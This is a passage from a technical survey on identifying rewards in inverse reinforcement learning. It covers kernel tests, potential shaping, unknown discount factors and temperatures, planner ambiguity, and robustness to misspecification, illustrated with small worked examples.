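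The test needs only K, the subspace of policy-preserving reward changes h from the first step of the test for weak identifiability. At every accessible pair of step and state, these satisfy

$$h(s,a) = D_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[D_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big],$$

where D_t(s) is the change in the value of state s at step t. Constants always belong to K, so its dimension is at least 1. The model is strongly identifiable if and only if it is exactly 1.

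In the deterministic two-state example, L is accessible at the first decision and both states are accessible at the second. Two actions at each of these give six equations:

- At the second decision, both rewards in L change by D₁(L), and both rewards in R change by D₁(R).
- At the first decision, the reward for staying in L changes by D₀(L) − D₁(L), and the reward for moving from L changes by D₀(L) − D₁(R).

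The seven unknowns are four changes to rewards and three changes to values. The two rewards in L change by the same amount, so the first-decision equations force D₁(L) and D₁(R) to be equal, and only constants remain. If both actions lead to the other state, the agent can only be in R at the second decision. The system then has four independent equations and six unknowns, so K has dimension 2.

The reduction is large in bigger domains. A grid with 25 cells, four actions and 15 decisions gives at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns. Unlike the graph tests, the kernel test gives an answer for the actual horizon, works with random transitions and several starting states, and needs no separate check of weak identifiability.

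The test works because the reward stays fixed. Each extra decision then adds equations for every accessible state and action, while the only new unknowns are the values of the states. If the reward could change at every decision, each one would add more unknowns than equations.

The graph and the matrix both require finitely many states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the underlying equation to continuous states and actions. They prove that, ignoring states and actions the agent visits with probability zero, a change to the reward preserves the distribution over trajectories exactly when the change satisfies the equation for some functions D_t. Behaviour therefore determines a reward that stays fixed over time, up to a constant, exactly when constants are again the only fixed changes that satisfy the equation.

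### Identifiable and unidentifiable grids

Shehab and colleagues apply the kernel test to three versions of their slippery 5 by 5 grid, where the agent starts from a single cell and makes 15 decisions.

The open grid passes the test from every starting cell, but it does not meet Cao and colleagues' simpler condition, because a cell away from the edge has five possible next cells but only four actions. That condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

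When Shehab and colleagues removed the option to stay in the same cell, the model was no longer strongly identifiable. If we colour the cells like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, just as every move in the two-state problem without staying takes it to the other state. So adding c to the rewards on black cells and subtracting c/γ from those on white cells leaves behaviour unchanged.

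A chance of staying put does not always make the reward identifiable. If this chance were the same for every action in every cell, adding c to the reward on black cells and subtracting c on white ones would change the agent's expected future reward by the same amount whichever action it chose. Its behaviour would not change, so the model would not be identifiable even though the domain graph would be aperiodic. Away from the edges of the grid, every action has the same chance of leaving the agent where it is. The information that separates the colours must therefore come from the edges, where some neighbouring cells are missing. Similarly, the mouse in the maze must be able to choose to remain still, because occasional failures to move might not be enough to make its reward identifiable.

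The second version is the grid with the strip that the agent can leave but not enter. It fails the test when the agent starts inside the strip, because K then has more than one dimension.

In the third version, a wall runs beside the left column, where an agent can only move up. An agent that starts in the bottom left corner has to climb along the wall before it can cross to the right side of the grid. The model is again not strongly identifiable, and the rewards that can change without affecting behaviour are those in the cells along the wall. This is the grid where the two landmark features restored identifiability.

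## Why does one policy leave the reward open over an infinite horizon?

Over a finite horizon, the observer can work backwards from the last decision, but an infinite horizon has no last decision. The soft-optimal policy is also the same at every step, so once the observer knows it, watching for longer gives no new information.

### One reward for every value function

The softmax rule makes λ log π(a|s) equal to Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

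$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the equation above except V, and Cao and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that the policy does not restrict V. For any policy π that gives every action positive probability, any discount factor below 1, and any function v of the state, there is exactly one reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is the value function. Setting V = v in the equation gives that reward.

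No other reward can work, because the equation follows from the softmax rule. To check that this one does, put it into the formula for the value of a state:

$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')\mid s,a]\big)\Big) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda} = v(s).$$

So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. We still need to show that any other solution V equals v. Let m be the most by which V exceeds v in any state. The equation multiplies future values by γ, so V can exceed v in that state by at most γm. Then m ≤ γm, which is impossible if m is positive, so V never exceeds v. The same argument at the state where V falls furthest below v shows that the two are equal.

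In this version of the original stay-or-move problem, the agent acts forever, with a discount factor of 0.5 and λ = 1. Rewards of 1 for staying in L, 2 for staying in R and 0 for moving give L a value of 3.00 and R a value of 4.15. The agent stays with probability 0.61 in L and 0.93 in R. All three reward functions in the table produce this policy.

| Value of L | Value of R | Stay in L | Move from L | Stay in R | Move from R |
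|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 4.15 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.93 | −0.07 | −2.65 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.50 | 3.07 | −0.07 | −4.65 |

Under the original reward, R is the better state. Under the substitute reward in the bottom row, L is better, and both actions in L earn more than either action in R. The agent still spends most of its time in R, because it earns 3.07 for leaving L and loses 4.65 if it goes back.

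In the middle row, each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) describes this as a particularly simple one of the rewards that fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) calls it the "trivial estimator" because it fits any behaviour perfectly and generally differs from the true reward. Every state has value zero under this reward, so the agent has no reason to look ahead.

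Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns free, one per state. A grid with 25 cells and four actions has 100 rewards and 75 independent probabilities. Adding actions does not reduce the number of free unknowns, because each action adds as many unknown rewards as independent probabilities.

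One of the n free numbers corresponds to adding the same constant c to every reward, which is harmless and raises every value by c/(1 − γ). The other n − 1 affect how the rewards of different states and actions compare.

### Potential shaping

Suppose two rewards produce the same policy. The difference h between them and the difference D between their value functions then satisfy the equation from the finite-horizon tests, except that D no longer depends on the step:

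$$h(s,a) = D(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb E[D(s')\mid s,a].$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied the transformation in this equation for a different purpose in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Designers often add rewards to guide a learning agent towards a goal, but these can backfire. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for stepping away, can collect bonuses for ever by going back and forth.

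Potential shaping, which appeared in the loan example, avoids this. For some function Φ of the state, called the potential, the designer adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for going from s to s′. If Φ is higher near the goal, the agent gains by approaching and loses by retreating. Ng and colleagues show that this never changes which policies are optimal. They also show that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other transformation is safe in general, although others may be safe in particular environments.

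Setting Φ = −D and averaging over the next state gives h. The averaging is needed because h depends only on the state and action. Kang gives a short proof that the change does not affect a soft-optimal policy. It raises every Q value in a state s by the same amount, D(s), which cancels in the softmax.

In 1999, Ng and colleagues asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. In 2021, Cao and colleagues instead fixed one environment and one policy and asked which rewards fit. If the agent is soft-optimal, potential shaping generates all of these rewards, because the policy's exact probabilities rule out every other change. If the agent simply maximises reward, other changes can fit too. In the commuter example, any repair cost between 0 and 1.8 produced the same behaviour.

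### Why weak identifiability can survive

In a deterministic domain, the values of D at intermediate states cancel along a trajectory, as they did over a finite horizon:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t h(s_t,a_t) = D(s_0).$$

Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every trajectory from a given start by the same amount. Rewards that produce the same behaviour are trajectory equivalent, and the entropy objective makes the model proper, so the model is weakly identifiable. It is not strongly identifiable if it has more than one accessible state, because any D that varies between states changes the rewards by more than a constant.

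In the stay-or-move problem, an agent that starts in L earns a total of 2 under the original reward if it always stays and 0 if it always moves. Under the substitute reward, the totals are about 3 and 1, so the difference is still 2, even though all four individual rewards have changed.

Random transitions again break the cancellation. In the slippery version, a move succeeds with probability 0.9. If D is 0 in L and 10 in R, the reward for moving from L changes by −0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = −4.5. If the move succeeds, the changes to later rewards add 5 on average in present value, so the net change is 0.5. If it fails, they add nothing on average, so the net change is −4.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these net changes average zero, so the agent's choice is unaffected. But the totals of individual trajectories change by different amounts, so the rewards are not trajectory equivalent.

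Over an infinite horizon, D can be any function of the state. So with unrestricted rewards and a positive discount factor, a single accessible action with an uncertain result prevents weak identifiability. The same was true over a finite horizon when the reward could vary with time, but the slippery problem was strongly identifiable over two decisions with a fixed reward.

Weak identifiability still fails if we let the reward depend on the next state. Shaping would then shift all trajectories from a given start equally, even with random transitions. But we could also add a bonus for one outcome of an action and subtract enough from another to keep the action's average reward the same, which would change how trajectories compare without affecting behaviour.

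Shaping preserves comparisons between policies even with randomness. The cancellation still holds on average, so shaping changes every policy's expected total reward from a given start s₀ by the same amount, D(s₀). Van der Laan and colleagues use this to evaluate policies without finding the true reward. They replace the true reward with the logarithm of the observed policy and still obtain the correct difference in expected reward between any two policies in the same environment.

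### What a last decision adds

If the agent makes only N decisions, shaping with a fixed D changes the total reward of a trajectory in a deterministic domain by

$$D(s_0) - \gamma^N D(s_N).$$

The agent can influence where it finishes but not where it starts, so the second term can change its behaviour. In the stay-or-move problem, D is about 1 in L and −4.15 in R when we switch from the original reward to the substitute, so the switch gives the agent an extra reason to finish in R. The table shows how likely the agent is to stay in L under each reward when it has a fixed number of decisions left.

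| Decisions left | Original reward | Substitute reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| No limit | 0.61 | 0.61 |

An observer who sees the last decision can easily tell the rewards apart. With four decisions left, the probabilities under the two rewards are almost equal. A long finite horizon therefore gives mostly the same information as an infinite one, and the last few decisions are what distinguish these two rewards.

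The finite-horizon results assume that the terminal reward is known, that the reward does not change over time, and that the observer knows when the horizon ends. Each assumption rules out a way of hiding the change. An unknown terminal reward could absorb the unwanted term, as in the earlier example with a bonus for finishing in R. If the reward could vary over time, D could vary too and reach zero by the end. Without a known end, the observer could not tell which decisions had few others after them. Under these assumptions, the only remaining ambiguities are the constant and, in some domains, those from the previous section.

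### Unknown horizons and changing rewards

An observer often records only part of a longer run. The value of the last recorded state then acts as an unknown terminal reward, and a change in it can cancel the effect of shaping on the policy. Ten decisions recorded from the middle of a run therefore leave at least one free number per state in the reward, as an infinite horizon does.

Assuming that the recording shows the whole run is worse. Suppose an observer watches the infinite-horizon agent in the stay-or-move problem for ten decisions and believes that the run ends there, with no terminal reward. The agent's policy never changes. Under the observer's model, the logarithm of that policy is a reward that would produce this behaviour, because it gives every state a value of zero however many decisions remain. The model is also strongly identifiable, so this is the only possible reward, up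 to a constant. The observer would conclude that moving from R earns 1.72 less than moving from L, when both earn 0. They could not detect the mistake from the data, because their model fits the data perfectly.

The agent may not know the horizon either. If the run has the same probability q of continuing after each decision, the future always looks the same to the agent, and it never knows which decision will be the last. It therefore behaves as if the horizon were infinite and the discount factor were γq, so its policy again leaves one free number per state in the reward.

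If the reward may vary with time, one policy doesn't determine it, even when the horizon and terminal reward are known. For any choice of value for each state at each decision, some reward fits the policy. This leaves one free number per accessible state and decision, so a longer horizon adds more of them. The result is the same as in the infinite-horizon case, with time counted as part of the state.

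### The same result in econometrics

Economists had already found this freedom in dynamic discrete choice, where random shocks to the appeal of each option replace the entropy bonus. Rust showed in 1994 that these models are generally not identified. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, determined exactly how much the data leave undetermined. They point out that Rust's proof does not cover their model because it assumes there are no shocks.

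Magnac and Thesmar start from an inversion that Hotz and Miller published in 1993. If the analyst knows the distribution of the shocks, the choice probabilities in each state determine the differences between the values of the options. With Gumbel shocks, choices follow the softmax rule, so these differences equal the differences in log probability. Magnac and Thesmar then choose one option as a reference. If the analyst also knows the discount factor and the reference option's current and future utility, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data (Proposition 2). If the analyst assumes something different about any of these quantities, another set of utilities fits equally well.

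For a soft-optimal agent over an infinite horizon, assuming the reward of a reference action b is another way of choosing v. Rearranging the reward equation for that action gives

$$v(s) = r(s,b) - \lambda \log \pi(b\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb E[v(s')\mid s,b].$$

Because γ is below 1, this has exactly one solution for v. In the example, fixing a reward of 0 for moving in both states gives values of 3.00 and 4.15 and recovers the original rewards.

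Magnac and Thesmar also show that, once the analyst fixes the discount factor and the shock distribution, the data determine the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the agent takes some option now and the reference option next time, and then chooses optimally. In the second, it takes the reference option both times before choosing optimally. With moving as the reference option, the advantage of staying in L now is 1.29 under both the original reward and the substitute. In a static problem, this difference would be the difference in utility, but in a dynamic problem it also includes the effect of the first choice on what follows.

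They credit Manski with proving in 1993 that choices do not reveal the discount factor, because a static model can reproduce the behaviour of any dynamic one. Taking the logarithm of the policy as the reward gives such a static model. *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) infers from Proposition 2 that, without additional restrictions, data on choices and states cannot refute a dynamic discrete choice model. The same is true of the soft-optimal model over an infinite horizon. An animal that chose its actions by a random habit unrelated to any reward would still appear to maximise one, as long as its choices depended only on the current state and gave every action positive probability.

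They treat time as part of the state, which lets utility change from period to period. They find that a terminal date then adds no identifying power, even with known terminal values, because the analyst still has to assume the utility of the reference option in every period. If they instead hold their identified difference between plans constant over time, this adds a restriction, and with three periods it can even determine the discount factor. Their finding about terminal dates seems to contradict the finite-horizon theorems, but the two literatures agree once we separate the effect of a known end from that of a reward that does not change.

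Researchers therefore studied the identifiability of rewards before 2021. Rawat and Rust trace the non-identification result through Hotz and Miller, Rust, Ng and colleagues, and Magnac and Thesmar. In 2021, Kim and colleagues and Cao and colleagues made a narrower contribution by giving conditions on the domain and the horizon under which a reward that stays fixed over time is identifiable. Cao and colleagues also stated explicitly the freedom left in the reward over an infinite horizon for agents with an entropy bonus.

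### Continuous states and actions

The 2021 proofs cover finitely many states and actions. Cao and colleagues expected their results to carry over to continuous problems with some technical care. Kang states the infinite-horizon result for continuous states with finitely many actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) allow both states and actions to be continuous, for a finite horizon and bounded rewards that may vary with time. In their setting, the free numbers become free functions of the state, one for each decision.

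Continuous problems add another source of ambiguity. If a robot arm can stop at any angle, it may have zero probability of stopping at exactly 30 degrees, and changing the reward at that angle alone would not affect its behaviour. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, only potential shaping and changes of this kind preserve behaviour. The set of such zero-probability changes does not depend on the true reward, because the same events have zero probability for all soft-optimal agents in a given domain.

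Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an equivalent condition that does not use potentials. They treat the change as a reward in its own right and calculate how much of it the agent can expect to collect after each action if it then follows its current policy. The change preserves behaviour exactly when, in each state at each step, this amount is the same for all actions, again ignoring events of probability zero.

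## How does the assumed decision rule change what can be identified?

Over an infinite horizon, a soft-optimal policy leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. That count depends on how the agent turns its reward into a policy. Some other decision rules leave more of the reward undetermined, and an analyst who is unsure of the rule faces further ambiguity.

### Ambiguity as a partition

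Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat any data source as a function f of the reward. For a demonstrator, f(r) is the policy that the reward r produces. If the true reward is r*, infinite data determine f(r*) exactly but cannot distinguish r* from any other reward with the same value of f. Grouping rewards by their value of f gives a partition of the set of all rewards, and this partition completely describes the ambiguity of the data. The cell that contains r* is the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards that fit the behaviour under the assumed model.

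The partition of f refines that of another function g if every cell of f lies inside a cell of g:

$$f \preceq g \iff \big(f(r)=f(\hat r)\;\Rightarrow\; g(r)=g(\hat r)\big)\ \text{ for all } r,\hat r .$$

Data from f are then at least as informative as data from g. The function g can also stand for something the analyst wants to compute from the reward, such as a best policy. Then f ⪯ g means that the data are sufficient to compute it, because every reward in the feasible set gives the same answer. Refinement also implies that a quantity computed from another leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward. For instance, if the policy can be computed from the Q-values, any two rewards with the same Q-values must also have the same policy.

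Rewards can be partitioned by behaviour, by trajectory equivalence or by state-action equivalence. A model is proper if the trajectory partition refines the behaviour partition, weakly identifiable if these two partitions are the same, and strongly identifiable if the behaviour and state-action partitions are the same. In a proper model with a fixed horizon, the state-action partition refines the trajectory partition, which in turn refines the behaviour partition, so strong identifiability implies weak identifiability.

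### Three decision rules

Skalse and colleagues compare three behavioural models over an infinite horizon. An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest value. A Boltzmann-rational agent applies the softmax rule to Q*, the value of taking an action now and behaving optimally afterwards, so it ignores the randomness of its own future choices. A soft-optimal agent also applies the softmax rule, but its values account for that randomness and the entropy bonus it earns.

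The table shows what each agent does in the stay-or-move problem with a discount factor of 0.5 and a temperature of 1. Staying earns 1 in L and 2 in R, and moving earns 0.

| Behavioural model | Stays in L | Stays in R | Behaviour determines the reward up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | either action | always | optimality-preserving transformations |
| Boltzmann-rational | 0.50 | 0.95 | potential shaping and successor-state redistribution |
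| Soft-optimal | 0.61 | 0.93 | potential shaping and successor-state redistribution |

Successor-state redistribution changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. It matters only if the reward can depend on the next state.

An optimality-preserving transformation allows far more. It replaces r with any r̂ for which some function ψ of the state satisfies

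$$\mathbb E\big[\hat r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi(s')\big]\;\le\;\psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under r. The function ψ acts as a new value function. The analyst can choose it freely and then set the rewards of the optimal actions to match, while the reward of every other action only has to be low enough. If we choose ψ = 0 in the example, then staying in L, moving from L and staying in R must all earn 0, and moving from R can earn any negative number. The rewards (0, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 0, −1,000) therefore produce the same optimal actions as the original (1, 0, 2, 0).

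In L, staying for ever and moving to R are both worth 2, so an optimal agent can do either. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, and they ignore the exact probabilities. Without the first assumption, an action that the agent never takes might still be optimal, and a constant reward would again fit any policy. Ignoring the exact probabilities rules out the strange possibility that the agent encodes its whole reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which it breaks a tie.

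Optimal agents also leave parts of the environment unvisited. One that starts in R stays there, so an observer never sees what it would do in L and learns only that L is not attractive enough to move to. If moving from R earns 0 and staying there earns 2, staying in L could earn as much as 3.9 per step and the agent would still stay in R, because moving means giving up a step's reward. A Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent eventually visits every state it can reach, so its trajectories reveal its policy in all of them.

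### Why noise reveals the size of a preference

Noise helps identify the reward here, as it did with the soft-optimal commuter, whose frequency of repairs revealed their cost. A Boltzmann-rational agent in R leaves 4.7 per cent of the time, so the log odds of staying are 3, which is the difference between the values of staying and leaving. If leaving earned −1 instead of 0, the difference would be 4 and the agent would leave only 1.8 per cent of the time. An optimal agent would never leave in either case.

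Rearranging the Boltzmann rule gives an equation much like the one for soft-optimal agents. With inverse temperature β,

$$r(s,a)=\tfrac1\beta\Big(\log\pi(a\mid s)-\max_b\log\pi(b\mid s)\Big)+V^*(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^*(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

The policy fixes the first term and leaves V* free, so the ambiguity is again one number per state. The finite-horizon tests also apply, because if two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour, their Q-values differ by an amount that depends only on the step and the state, which was the only assumption behind the kernel test.

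In the dynamic discrete choice models that Rawat and Rust survey, hidden shocks overturn weak preferences more often than strong ones. An observer who knows how the shocks are distributed can therefore infer how strong a preference is from how often the agent chooses against it.

An agent's mistakes reveal how much better one action is than another only if they become rarer as the difference in value grows, and only if the observer knows how quickly they do. Suppose instead that an agent takes the best action 90 per cent of the time, however large the difference. Its mistakes then contain no information about the size of the difference, and an observer who assumed the Boltzmann rule would conclude that in every choice between two actions, the values differed by 2.2.

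Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern when people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating behaviour. Comparisons with Boltzmann noise reveal more about the reward than perfectly accurate ones, which reveal only how the trajectories are ranked. They note that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having infinite data.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

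So far the reward has depended only on the state and the action, but suppose it can also depend on the next state. The commuter earns 2 on average from riding a sound bicycle, which stays sound with probability 0.8 and is worn the next morning with probability 0.2. The reward could be 2 in both cases, 3 if the bicycle stays sound and −2 if it wears out, or 0 if it stays sound and 10 if it wears out. All three options average 2, and an agent that maximises expected reward cares only about the average. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the commuter dislikes wear, enjoys it or is indifferent to it.

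This is successor-state redistribution. Formally, r and r̂ differ by it if

$$\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat r(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a,s')\big]\quad\text{for all } s,a .$$

It also lets the reward for an impossible transition take any value.

The extra ambiguity can be large. An action with m possible outcomes has m rewards instead of one, and behaviour depends only on their average, so m − 1 of them can be chosen freely. A 25-cell grid with four actions, where a slip can move the agent to any neighbouring cell or leave it in place, has 100 state-action pairs but 420 possible transitions. The policy supplies only 75 independent probabilities in either case, so giving each transition its own reward raises the number of free quantities from 25 to 345.

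Restricting the reward to states and actions leaves the potential Φ arbitrary, even though the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' count of one free number per state. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why shaping and redistribution have to be considered together. Shaping may produce a reward that depends on the next state, but redistribution can then replace the shaping term with its average, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), which depends only on the state and action. The starting and final rewards both belong to the restricted family, even if the one in between does not. In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues instead treat the two changes separately and take the view that the restriction removes some of the potential shaping.

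### An unknown discount factor

Over an infinite horizon, the same policy can be soft-optimal under any discount factor below 1, but the reward it implies depends on that factor. If moving earns 0 in both L and R and the agent is completely myopic, the policy implies that staying earns 0.43 in L and 2.57 in R. The same policy implies rewards of 1 and 2 if the discount factor is 0.5, and 1.24 and 1.76 if it is 0.9.

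Economists address this with exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that some difference between two situations affects the agent's prospects but not its current reward. If the agent still chooses differently, it must care about the future, and the size of the change in its choices indicates how much. In *Identifying the discount factor*, Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord prove that each such restriction gives one equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation has finitely many solutions but can have more than one, so a restriction narrows the possible values of the discount factor but doesn't always identify it uniquely.

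The stay-or-move problem shows how such an equation works. With moving fixed at 0, the policy implies

$$r(R,\text{stay})-r(L,\text{stay}) \;\approx\; 0.43+1.72\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

An analyst who knew that staying earns exactly 1 more in R than in L could solve for γ and get 0.5, but the information would come entirely from that assumption about rewards.

Another approach is to observe several experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons. If the analyst knows their discount factors, two experts can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* studies the case where the analyst does not know them and the reward depends only on the state. If the experts are soft-optimal and the analyst guesses their discount factors wrongly, either no reward fits all the policies, or exactly one does, up to a constant,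 and it may not be the true reward.

Both results appear in the two-state problem. Suppose being in R earns 2 more than being in L, whatever the agent does. The agent can reach both states from either one, so the value of R also exceeds the value of L by 2, and an expert in R with discount factor γ has log odds of 2γ of staying there. Experts with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8 therefore have log odds of 0.8 and 1.6. An analyst who guesses 0.5 and 0.8 needs a reward difference of 1.6 to fit the first expert and 2 to fit the second, so no single reward fits both. Guesses of 0.2 and 0.4 are also wrong, but with them a reward difference of 4 fits both experts perfectly.

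A third expert would not expose the second mistake in such a small problem, because halving every discount factor and doubling the reward difference would still fit. In larger problems, each additional expert adds many action probabilities but only one unknown. The paper's experiments support this, since with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit.

### An unknown temperature and a mixed population

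Doubling both the rewards and the temperature λ leaves a soft-optimal policy unchanged. An observer who does not know λ therefore cannot identify the scale of the reward, but can still identify the ratios between preferences. For instance, the observer could learn that one trajectory is preferred to a second twice as strongly as to a third, but not how strong either preference is in absolute terms. This matters little if there is only one demonstrator.

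The ambiguity between reward and consistency becomes more serious when there are several demonstrators. If one animal heads straight for a feeding ground and another wanders, the second may want something else, or it may want the same thing and choose less consistently. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) tries to separate these explanations using trajectories that aren't labelled by who produced them. Its model has K reward functions and H temperatures. Each trajectory comes from one of the K × H combinations and keeps the same reward and temperature throughout.

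A mixture of agents adds another ambiguity. Suppose half the agents stay in L with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. In a single decision, this population looks the same as one in which every agent stays with probability 0.7. Over two decisions, 53 per cent of the mixed population stay both times, compared with 49 per cent of the uniform one, because an agent who stayed once is more likely to belong to the group with the higher probability of staying.

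Zhu and colleagues therefore require sufficiently long trajectories, restrict the rewards to a centred and normalised class, and assume a known environment with finitely many states. They then give conditions under which the distribution of trajectories determines the rewards, the temperatures, the share of each combination and the numbers K and H, except for the order in which the analyst labels the classes. Under the same conditions, a model with a single temperature cannot produce the same distribution of trajectories as a model with several, even if it has as many components.

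They apply the method to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks. A model with four reward classes and three temperatures scored better than the single-temperature alternatives on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that migrates south-west, and older birds to one that stays in the north. Within a reward class, birds with a higher fitted temperature changed direction more and tended to fly further ahead along the route.

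We should interpret the last finding in light of the normalisation, which gives every reward the same size by convention. A higher temperature can therefore mean either that a bird cares less about its destination or that it chooses more erratically. Even with the theorem, behaviour determines only the ratio of reward to temperature.

### An unknown planning rule

The most ambitious version of the problem is to learn the reward and the whole decision rule together. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) call the decision rule a planner and ask which pairs of planner and reward produce the observed policy. Without restrictions on the planner, the policy rules out no reward, because for any reward, some planner turns it into that policy.

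Take the soft-optimal agent that stays with probability 0.61 in L and 0.93 in R. At least four explanations fit:

- It is soft-optimal, and staying earns 1 in L and 2 in R.
- It is myopic, and each action earns the logarithm of its probability.
- It seeks out low reward in the same noisy way that a soft-optimal agent seeks high reward, and staying earns −1 in L and −2 in R.
- It acts from habit, and its reward could be anything.

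Skalse and Abate summarise a result showing that a preference for explanations whose planner and reward are jointly simple always admits degenerate solutions. A description of the true planner and reward is also a description of the policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. Adding a few fixed instructions, such as "follow this policy whatever the reward", turns that description into a degenerate explanation. However complicated the agent is, some degenerate explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the true one, and it may well be shorter.

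Observing an agent in more environments does not resolve planner ambiguity either, because in every environment an agent that minimises the negative of a reward behaves exactly like one that maximises the reward. A change of environment can, however, expose potential shaping.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

In practice, analysts choose a behavioural model and hope it is close enough. Suppose the analyst assumes that a reward r produces behaviour f(r), but the agent actually follows g. The analyst sees g(r*) and picks a reward r̂ with f(r̂) = g(r*). Skalse and Abate call f robust to this error if every such r̂ is equivalent to r* in the sense the analyst needs. Their looser standard of equivalence requires r̂ and r* to have the same optimal policies. Their stricter one requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order, which happens exactly when they differ by some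 combination of potential shaping, successor-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

| Assumed model | Harmless errors if only optimal policies matter | Harmless errors if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | the ranking is not identifiable even without error |
| Boltzmann-rational | any rule that gives every action positive probability and the optimal actions the highest | wrong temperature only |
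| Soft-optimal | no simple description | wrong entropy weight only |

A wrong temperature does no harm because an agent with twice the assumed temperature behaves like one with the assumed temperature and half the reward, and halving the reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that all harmless errors have this form, in which the agent behaves as if it had swapped its reward for an equivalent one and then followed the assumed model.

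This also explains why the optimality model tolerates no error. A model can tolerate error only if its partition of the rewards is strictly finer than the analyst needs. Optimal behaviour distinguishes rewards exactly as finely as the looser standard requires, so any departure from the model puts some reward in the wrong cell of the partition. A Boltzmann-rational policy contains more detail about the strength of preferences than that standard requires, so an error that affects only this extra detail does not matter.

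The two softmax models look similar, but confusing them can reverse a conclusion. If the reward for staying in L is reduced from 1 to 0.9, moving to R is optimal, since it is worth 2 while staying forever is worth 1.8. A soft-optimal agent still stays in L with probability 0.57, because the entropy bonus adds much more to the value of L than to that of R, where one action dominates. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that staying is optimal, though following that conclusion would lose only a tenth of the achievable reward. Under a definition that requires exact equivalence, this small error counts as much as a disastrous one.

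### How small errors become large

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures errors in the inferred reward with a distance called STARC. It replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, scales the results to length one, and halves the distance between them. Rewards that rank all policies identically are at distance 0, and rewards that rank them in opposite orders are at distance 1. Most pairs are close to 0.5, so a guarantee that the distance is at most 0.5 is weak. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward loses little under the other.

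By this measure, neither softmax model can guarantee an accurate reward if the observed policy is even slightly off. The proof uses agents that are nearly indifferent between their options. For example, a commuter who repairs the bicycle with probability 0.501 and one who repairs it with probability 0.499 have nearly identical policies but opposite preferences. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because adding a large constant makes a reward large without affecting behaviour.

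An analyst can at least recognise this danger, since it arises when choices are close to uniform. Very consistent agents pose a different danger. Reducing an agent's error rate from one in a thousand choices to one in a million barely changes its policy, but it doubles the preference that the softmax rule implies, from 6.9 to 13.8.

A wrong discount factor is harder to notice. The paper proves that no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible under any of the three decision rules, however small the mistake. In the earlier loan example, the rewards of 0.9 for borrowing and −1 for acting in debt cancel at a discount factor of 0.9, so an agent that uses 0.89 gains only 0.01 by borrowing. If the rewards are 900 and −1,000, it gains 10 and borrows almost every time. An analyst who still assumes 0.9 infers a reward that strongly favours borrowing, although the true reward would make an agent with that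 discount factor indifferent. The damage depends on the size of the gains and losses that nearly cancel, and the theory does not limit that size.

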